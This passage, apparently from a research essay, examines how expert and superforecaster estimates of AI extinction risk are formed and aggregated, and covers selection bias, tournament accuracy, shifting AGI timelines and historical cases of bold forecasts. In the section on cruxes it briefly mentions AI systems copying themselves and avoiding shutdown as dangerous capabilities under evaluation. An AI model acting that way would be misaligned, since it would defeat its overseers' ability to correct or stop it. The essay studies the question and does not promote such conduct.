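Field included an experiment in which each respondent read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, which counts a little against the ignorance reading. But the passages took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got far enough to answer afterwards, or about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

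At Harvard, an hour of talk did change the newcomers' estimates, which slightly supports the ignorance reading. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. In the first questionnaire, how much people had already heard about the subject did not predict their estimates, so the audience did not show the pattern that Field found. Selection may explain this too. People who know little about AI risk but spend an evening at a talk on it are probably worried already, while those who know little and aren't worried stay at home.

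A study could separate the two explanations only if it started before people chose what to read. Researchers could ask several hundred first-year doctoral students in machine learning for their estimates, then randomly assign them to a term-long course on AI safety or an equally long course on something else. If ignorance keeps estimates low, the students who took the safety course should give higher estimates a year later. If people learn about the subject because they are already concerned, the course should change little, but the students who gave high estimates at the start should later read more and take safety jobs. Both explanations could be true. A third group should study the best sceptical arguments, because a course containing only warnings might raise estimates whether or not the warnings are sound. The researchers would also have to follow up the students who dropped out, or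 selection would bias the results again.

### Incentives to name a bold number

Some people suspect that high estimates are insincere. Axios reports that when Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%, weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, many people took it for a blunder or for marketing by fear. The marketing theory fits badly with his other remarks, which companies don't usually make to investors. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", and he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

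The surveys show no sign that working for a company raises people's estimates. Industry and academic researchers had the same median estimate in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Field's industry respondents, who numbered fewer than twenty, agreed more than the academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated. If company interests affect ordinary researchers at all, they may lead them to play down the risk, although people who worry less may simply be more willing to take those jobs. These findings are not evidence about chief executives.

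The effect of reputation on people's answers is harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment in the safety community, but they don't measure this. Others point out that safety researchers' jobs depend on the danger seeming real. The usual reply is that anyone who wanted money or fame would pick another career. A low number could also be a signal, among people who pride themselves on not falling for hype. A survey could test for these effects by randomly assigning some respondents to answer anonymously and others to answer under their own names.

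Attention probably matters most by affecting which estimates get repeated. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, but a researcher who says 3% rarely makes the news. This can distort the public's impression of what researchers think even if nobody exaggerates.

### Why trimming can't repair a selected panel

Trimming removes answers that are unusual within a group. It can't correct for a group that is itself unusual, because most of its members share the distortion. In a hypothetical profession of 1,100 researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 50%. If one in a hundred of the first group and half of the second go into safety work, a survey of safety workers will reach 10 people who say 1% and 50 who say 50%.

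| | Whole profession | Safety workers |
|---|---|---|
| People who say 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| People who say 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Median | 1% | 50% |
| Average | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Average after dropping the top and bottom tenth | 1% | 45.9% |

An estimate of 50% is an outlier in the whole profession, and trimming removes everyone who gives it. Among safety workers, including some of those same people, 50% is the median. Trimming this group's answers removes six people from each end, and the six at the bottom are more than half of the members who represent the profession's majority view. This moves the group's average further from the profession's. Using the median doesn't help here either, although it protects well against a few extreme answers.

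The real panels differ almost as much. The lowest answer at the summit, 5%, was the median among AI researchers in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor report that three-quarters of the XPT's AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or less, while three-quarters of the summit's respondents answered 14% or more. An answer of 13% would therefore have been high among the XPT's AI experts but low at the summit. Some of this gap exists because the summit's question was broader and came more than three years later.

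This doesn't show that the safety workers are wrong. In the invented profession, the hundred who say 50% may have seen something that the thousand missed, and gone into safety work for that reason. But because people who already believe the risk is high are more likely to go into safety work, their agreement with each other is only weak evidence that they're right.

Weighting can undo selection if the selection rates are known. In the example, each calm safety worker represents 100 researchers and each worried one represents two, so multiplying by those numbers recovers the original 1,000 and 100. Nobody knows the rates for real panels, and weighting can't restore a view that nobody in the sample holds. Nobody in the summit's published sample answered below 5%, so any reweighting of those 59 answers gives a result of at least 5%.

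## What forecasting tournaments show about high and low estimators

Forecasting tournaments can test people's judgement in a way that surveys on AI risk can't, because some tournament questions resolve within a few years. If the people with the highest or lowest risk estimates did badly on those questions, that would be a reason to discount their estimates. The XPT is the best place to look for such a pattern, because its participants forecast both extinction by 2100 and dozens of nearer events.

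### Paying for forecasts of the far future

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts, superforecasters debated other superforecasters and experts debated other experts. FRI next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate. In the last stage, participants submitted a final set of revised forecasts.

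Ordinary tournaments reward people once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored well if those predictions were close. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments.

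People who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower risk estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with FRI, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The median was 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts and 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people. If reciprocal scores measure general accuracy, this counts against the high estimates.

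But the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting each other. They did no better than the experts at predicting experts, and they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The method may also penalise outliers for misjudging other people's views, which they can do while being right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. A participant who estimated 0.1% and assumed that everyone else agreed would be penalised less, because many superforecasters were near 0.1%.

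### Thirty-eight known outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
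|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result favours the experts' view by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor for all four questions is probably much closer to 4 than to the roughly 65 you get by multiplying the four ratios, because the questions measured the same wave of AI systems and so were not independent.

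The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount. In both fields the experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Discarding the fastest forecasts in 2022 would therefore have removed some of the best ones about AI along with some of the worst ones about hydrogen.

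The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

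Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform made the largest errors. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

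### Accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations for AI and for the other risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither high nor low estimators scored noticeably worse on the nearer questions, which suggests that neither group is generally bad at forecasting. This fits badly with how each side explains the other's estimates. Sceptics suspect that people with a high p(doom) are poor forecasters who get carried away by dramatic arguments, while worried people suspect that those near zero are poor forecasters who can't imagine the world changing.

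The result is still weak, because 38 questions are too few to rank people reliably. In a tournament of 38 independent yes-or-no questions, each with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who always said 60% would have about a three in ten chance of getting a better Brier score than one who always said 50%. The real questions were probably less informative, because several had correlated outcomes and many concerned events that nearly everybody rightly called unlikely.

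The sample was also small. With 169 participants, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and among the 29 AI experts it can produce one of 0.38. Noise in the accuracy scores would also shrink any real correlation, so a modest tendency for better forecasters to give low estimates, or high ones, could have gone unnoticed. The extremes are even harder to assess, since the top and bottom 5% are only about eight people each.

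So the XPT doesn't show whether the people who estimated 50% or one in a million have a good or bad record. More resolved questions would only partly help, because skill at forecasting the next three years may not carry over to the next 75.

### Where the median works

The clearest finding on accuracy is that the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, enough to lift someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. A median hardly moves when one person changes 90% to 99%, so this is good evidence for ignoring extremes on questions like these. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about one million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts also did well. They generally matched the rate at which events occurred, though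 with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

This may not extend to rare catastrophes. Medians help most when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel. On AI progress, most forecasters erred in the same direction, and the most accurate forecasts were among the furthest from the median.

Errors about small probabilities also barely change a forecaster's score. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. Someone who says 1% can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who says 0% can expect 0.0100. Separating the two reliably would take well over a thousand such questions, yet only the first person would pay for a cheap precaution. A method can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions and be badly wrong about the rare events that matter most. The XPT's 38 outcomes included no global catastrophe, so they can't show whether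 the median forecast of one is any good.

### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds in the XPT, but that may have been partly because many of them barely talked to each other. In the comments on FRI's announcement, participants recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that most of their teammates appeared only under anonymous usernames. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

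FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more contact between participants. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

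The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not entirely because of persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

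As in the XPT, careless error is unlikely to explain a gap that remains after 30 or 80 hours of work with people who disagree. Both groups could also summarise the other side's arguments well, so the gap wasn't simply due to misunderstanding.

Both groups held out, so holding out can't show that either is right. People can defend a wrong assumption for 80 hours if nothing in the discussion tests it, and much of the disagreement here came down to assumptions that the discussion didn't test. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. For the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people may have looked mainly for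 evidence that confirmed their views because they expected no embarrassing feedback about the far future.

The search for cruxes found little that would settle the disagreement soon. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

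The groups were much closer about the long run. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also didn't think their low numbers meant that the danger was trivial. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

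### Timelines in late 2026

If the disagreement is largely about timing, recent forecasts of AI progress matter, and these have changed a lot. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, strictly defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the superforecasters expect it around 2047 and the experts around 2050. The definitions and panels differ, so only part of this change comes from forecasters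 changing their minds.

LEAP also measured changes of mind directly, by repeating a question from the summer of 2025. The question used a scale of technological importance on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Most individuals changed their forecasts by less than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

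The panel still forecast AI progress that was too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, was once well outside the mainstream. In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, its members described a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. They regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts then shifted several times:

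| Published | Forecast or assessment |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress has run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (later revised to about 75%) |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

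The first three rows come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model from three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Later in November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

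### Whether the fast forecasters were right

The people who expected fast progress did well compared with the crowd. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other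 important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Such cases can be given too much weight, because people remember the bold forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. Of the five that had resolved by September, only the forecast of an olympiad gold came true. The misses included Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that fits both records fairly well. If company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. The leaders were usually wrong about the date, but less wrong than people who expected it to take decades.

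The November revisions don't add much to this record because they are new forecasts for dates that haven't arrived. The AI Futures Project's change also rests mainly on METR's report about a single company. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several forecasters who now agree may all be wrong.

People who forecast AI progress accurately may not be as accurate about existential catastrophe. For AI to cause such a catastrophe, someone must build a sufficiently powerful system, and that system must then destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Fast progress is evidence about the first step. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration already agreed on something close to that step. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Their estimates of catastrophe still differed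 by a factor of more than 150.

The XPT's follow-up survey allows a more direct check. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, they raised their median to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Accepting the experts' view of progress therefore increased the superforecasters' median more than fourfold, but the experts' median was still six times as high.

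The LEAP experts' answers support the same conclusion. Their medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% should raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 8.4%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99%, they would have to accept his claim that nobody can keep a self-modifying system free of fatal errors. Olympiad medals are not evidence for or against that claim or LeCun's reassurance about badly designed containment.

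Fast progress should probably worry the 2023 sceptics more than these calculations suggest. They worried little about this century largely because they expected humans to stay in charge until about 2450. If AI overtakes humanity in the 2030s instead, they should move much of the 30% probability they spread over a thousand years to before 2100, unless they have another reason to think an early transition would be safer than a late one.

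The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, so if he does, that will favour the experts' view of progress by a factor of nine. FRI leaves open how much anyone should then trust the same people's forecasts about extinction by 2100.

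## Bold forecasts in other fields, where the outcome is known

Economics has a longer record than AI for judging how much one accurate forecast should raise trust in the next. In 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. Some listeners thought he was a madman, but a year later he was seen as a prophet. In *That guy who called the big one?*, Keohane (2011) followed his later forecasts. In October 2008 Roubini expected the government to have to close the markets for a week or two, which never happened. In January 2009 he expected oil to stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year just under $80. That March he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115.

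### One big hit and a poor record

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang think we should expect such records. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they argue that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In their model, forecasters see weak signals about the future. Good forecasters remember that extreme outcomes are rare and so make cautious forecasts, while poor ones overreact to the signal. Poor forecasters therefore make most of the extreme forecasts, including most of those that come true.

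A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose economic growth varies around its average, and a boom is growth more than two standard deviations above it, which happens 2.3% of the time. Two forecasters see the same signal, which is the true outcome plus noise with three times the outcome's variance. The careful forecaster divides the signal by four, which gives the best forecast because only a quarter of the signal's variance comes from the outcome. The overreacting forecaster uses the whole signal as the forecast.

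| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in standard deviations of growth | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| How often they predict a boom | once in 32,000 forecasts | once in 6 forecasts |
| Share of actual booms they predict | under 0.1% | 58% |

Anyone who judged these two by the booms they predicted would choose the one whose typical error is twice as large.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the people in the laboratory whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors. He attributes the wild predictions partly to personality, such as a tolerance for risk and for standing apart. The laboratory results suggest that some people make extreme predictions even without the obvious motive that television pundits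 have to be outrageous.

The real forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists, between July 2002 and July 2005. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had larger average errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. One analyst correctly called six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but his forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn, a bank executive, came first for 2005 after a jeans maker told him it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and he inferred that people had money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had been 43rd and 49th out of 55.

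Three years is a short sample. Keohane says the survey ran every six months, which would make about seven rounds, while Warwick Business School describes the forecasts as quarterly, which would make about a dozen. Fifty economists forecasting the same few quarters are not fifty independent tests, because one surprise in inflation affects everyone's score. The period also fell between two American recessions, so a habitual pessimist would have looked foolish in those years but better between 2006 and 2009. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, since a forecast far from the average misses by a lot whenever the outcome is ordinary. That doesn't refute Denrell and Fang's point that bold forecasters mostly miss, but the 0.53 correlation would probably be different over a different three years, and it could be much lower in a period with a crash.

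### A poor forecaster can still give a useful warning

This research supports the conclusion that someone who makes bold forecasts is probably not a good forecaster in general. People sometimes cite it as a reason to ignore bold forecasts, but such a forecast can still be evidence that the event is more likely than it seemed before. In the invented example, when the overreacting forecaster predicts a boom, one follows 8.4% of the time. That is about eleven false alarms for every hit, but it is also more than three and a half times the usual rate of 2.3%, so a listener who dismissed the prediction because of the forecaster's poor record would lose information.

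This forecaster knows exactly as much as the careful one, since dividing the bold forecasts by four would recover all the information in the careful ones. Denrell says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", which can be true even if the predictions contain information about the economy.

A third forecaster, who always predicts a boom, would also have a terrible record, despite never missing a boom. This forecaster's predictions are worthless because they are just as frequent when no boom is coming. Roubini's misses after 2008 don't show which kind of forecaster he was in 2006. To find out, we would need to know how often he forecast a crash in years when none came.

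Mainstream forecasters overreact too. Halperin and Mazlish studied average macroeconomic survey forecasts for 89 countries, some going back to 1989, and found that unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, at every horizon. Forecasts for two or more years ahead also changed too much in response to news. This favours moving an extreme forecast towards the ordinary rate instead of dropping it, though how far to move it depends on how noisy the signal is. Researchers can estimate that noise in macroeconomics from thousands of past forecasts. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, so anyone who lowers Yampolskiy's 99% or raises LeCun's 0.01% has to guess by how much.

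### Contests reward exaggeration

A forecaster can also report a more extreme probability than they believe. Under a "proper" scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that forecasters who also care about beating each other should typically push their reported probabilities towards zero or one, even under a proper rule.

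Suppose ten people compete for a single prize by forecasting whether a candidate will win an election, and all of them privately think the chance is 60%. The prize goes to the best Brier score, which will belong to whoever gave the highest probability if the candidate wins, or the lowest if the candidate loses. If one contestant says 100% and another says 0%, no one who gives their honest forecast of 60% can win. With many questions, exaggerating is riskier because each confident miss adds a large penalty, but there is still an incentive to do it.

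Exaggeration can make people who are privately well calibrated look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision-maker who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it. A contest organizer can also change the rules. Krause and co-authors (2021) designed a single-prize competition in which honesty is the best strategy and the most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else. The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster doesn't always win.

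People who publish a p(doom) compete for attention, as stock analysts do. *Standing out from the crowd* found that when an analyst issues an extremely optimistic forecast, investors react to it, the press covers it more, and other analysts make more extreme forecasts too. The analyst also becomes more likely to cover important clients. This doesn't prove that a particular extreme forecast is insincere, but it does mean that a group of forecasters can drift towards one end without learning anything new, and an extreme forecast then no longer looks like an outlier.

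Reviewing forecasts only after a disaster strengthens the incentive. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first knew everything about the outcome that anyone could predict. The second always forecast the average. The third, whom they call the extremist, knew as much as the first but added a large constant to every forecast.

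| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts were by far the worst across all outcomes but the best when only the most extreme outcomes were counted. A journalist who looks back only at crashes will therefore pick out the extremist as the best forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects to be judged this way should exaggerate on purpose, since no one will check the forecasts if the disaster never comes.

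The same habit leads people to punish others for reasonable reassurance. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Whether their statements were sensible depended on what they knew before the earthquake, not on how many people it killed.

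### How people treat an outlying adviser

Bold forecasts contain both noise and information, so it would be useful if people were good at telling the two apart. Experiments suggest that people judge a forecast mostly by how far it is from the other opinions, and especially from their own.

In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 historical events from the last 300 years. The students then saw two, four or eight other students' answers and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. Their answers improved a good deal, but they gave most weight to answers near their own first guess and largely ignored distant ones, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming. Dropping the answers furthest from the group's consensus would have worked better. If people treat risk estimates the same way, they will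 think they are removing obvious errors when they dismiss estimates far from their own, such as 90% for someone who starts at 0.5%, or 0.01% for someone who starts at 60%.

Consensus trimming worked for estimates of dates, which is evidence for discarding outliers. But a student who is 150 years out has usually guessed badly, and seldom has special knowledge. The experiment also drew its advisers at random from one pool of students, so none of them had seen evidence unavailable to the others.

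Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004), in *Combining advice*, found that people who saw a small set of opinions once tended to discount the extreme one. In a longer experiment with feedback, where the outlying adviser was sometimes accurate and sometimes not, people's habit of discounting outliers was easier to strengthen than to weaken. So a dissenter who has been right several times may still be discounted, which is the opposite of the celebrity that Denrell describes. The two findings are compatible because Roubini's audience knew about one spectacular success, while people in an experiment see a run of ordinary ones.

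Confidence also affects how much weight an opinion gets. In an experiment in Paris, 61 engineering students considered a possible loss of €1,000. When two experts agreed that the risk was somewhere between 0% and 20%, the students found the prospect as bad as a sure loss of €221 on average. When one expert confidently said 0% and the other confidently said 20%, the figure was only €102, although the midpoint was still 10%. When both experts confidently said 10%, it was €146. The most natural explanation is that the students gave more weight to the expert who was sure there would be no loss than to the one who said 20%, which left the outcome uncertain.

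A second experiment, in Rotterdam, gave weaker results. When the midpoint was 10%, students again treated vague experts as more alarming than experts who disagreed, but this time their choices when the experts disagreed were close to the midpoint. The researchers also asked students for their own probabilities. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, so the expert who was certain pulled it only about one percentage point above the midpoint. All the losses were hypothetical, and each case had only two experts, so neither could be an outlier. Yampolskiy and LeCun both sound certain and are both far from the crowd, and we can't tell from these experiments whether the certainty or the distance counts for more.

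### The space shuttle

A well-known disagreement over a small risk comes from the inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, wrote in his own appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

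The shuttle flew 135 missions, the last in 2011, and NASA lost Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman collected the engineers' figures after the accident, which might have frightened them into giving higher estimates. A stricter test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, of which one was lost. That record is still more than 300 times as likely if the chance of losing the shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100 as it is if the chance was 1 in 100,000. At least one high estimate also came before the accident. In his memoir of the inquiry, Feynman describes Louis Ullian, a range safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives to destroy it if it flew off course. Ullian looked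 at past rockets, allowed for the extra care that goes into crewed flights, and estimated the chance of failure at about 1%, while NASA told him it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers had access to the same information as Ullian. According to Feynman's appendix, 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. The managers replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The engineers who worked on the hardware had also seen cracks in turbine blades and hot-gas damage to the booster rockets' seals. Managers were reassured because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely. But 24 safe flights are only 1.27 times as likely if the risk of failure per flight is 1 in 100,000 as if it is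 1 in 100, so they were very weak evidence for the lower figure.

The engineers disagreed among themselves. For failures of the main engines alone, Feynman reports estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an outside consultant. NASA's later risk analyses put the danger on the earliest flights at around 1 in 10, so even the highest of the 1986 estimates may have been too low for those flights. Discarding the highest and lowest estimates would have removed the managers' error, but perhaps also the best estimate.

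### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in The Times in London. By his own account the remark irritated him, and while crossing a street soon afterwards he thought of a way atomic power might work. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process could multiply by itself. Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction.

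Rutherford's forecast was wrong, but it was not careless. He was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one. The particles almost always miss, so the method is hopeless as a source of power. Similarly, Denrell thinks the people who doubted Elvis Presley or the Beatles were probably being sensible, given what they knew.

Szilard had a mechanism that Rutherford had not considered, and it depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. But in 1933 Szilard couldn't name an element in which it would work, and he tried several over the next five years without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and within weeks Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter. The mechanism made the idea worth testing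 but didn't show that it was right, and an observer in November 1938 would have had good reason to dismiss Szilard as a crank.

Szilard also recalled that, early in 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi didn't dispute the figure, but he said ten per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it.

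### Snow's certainty

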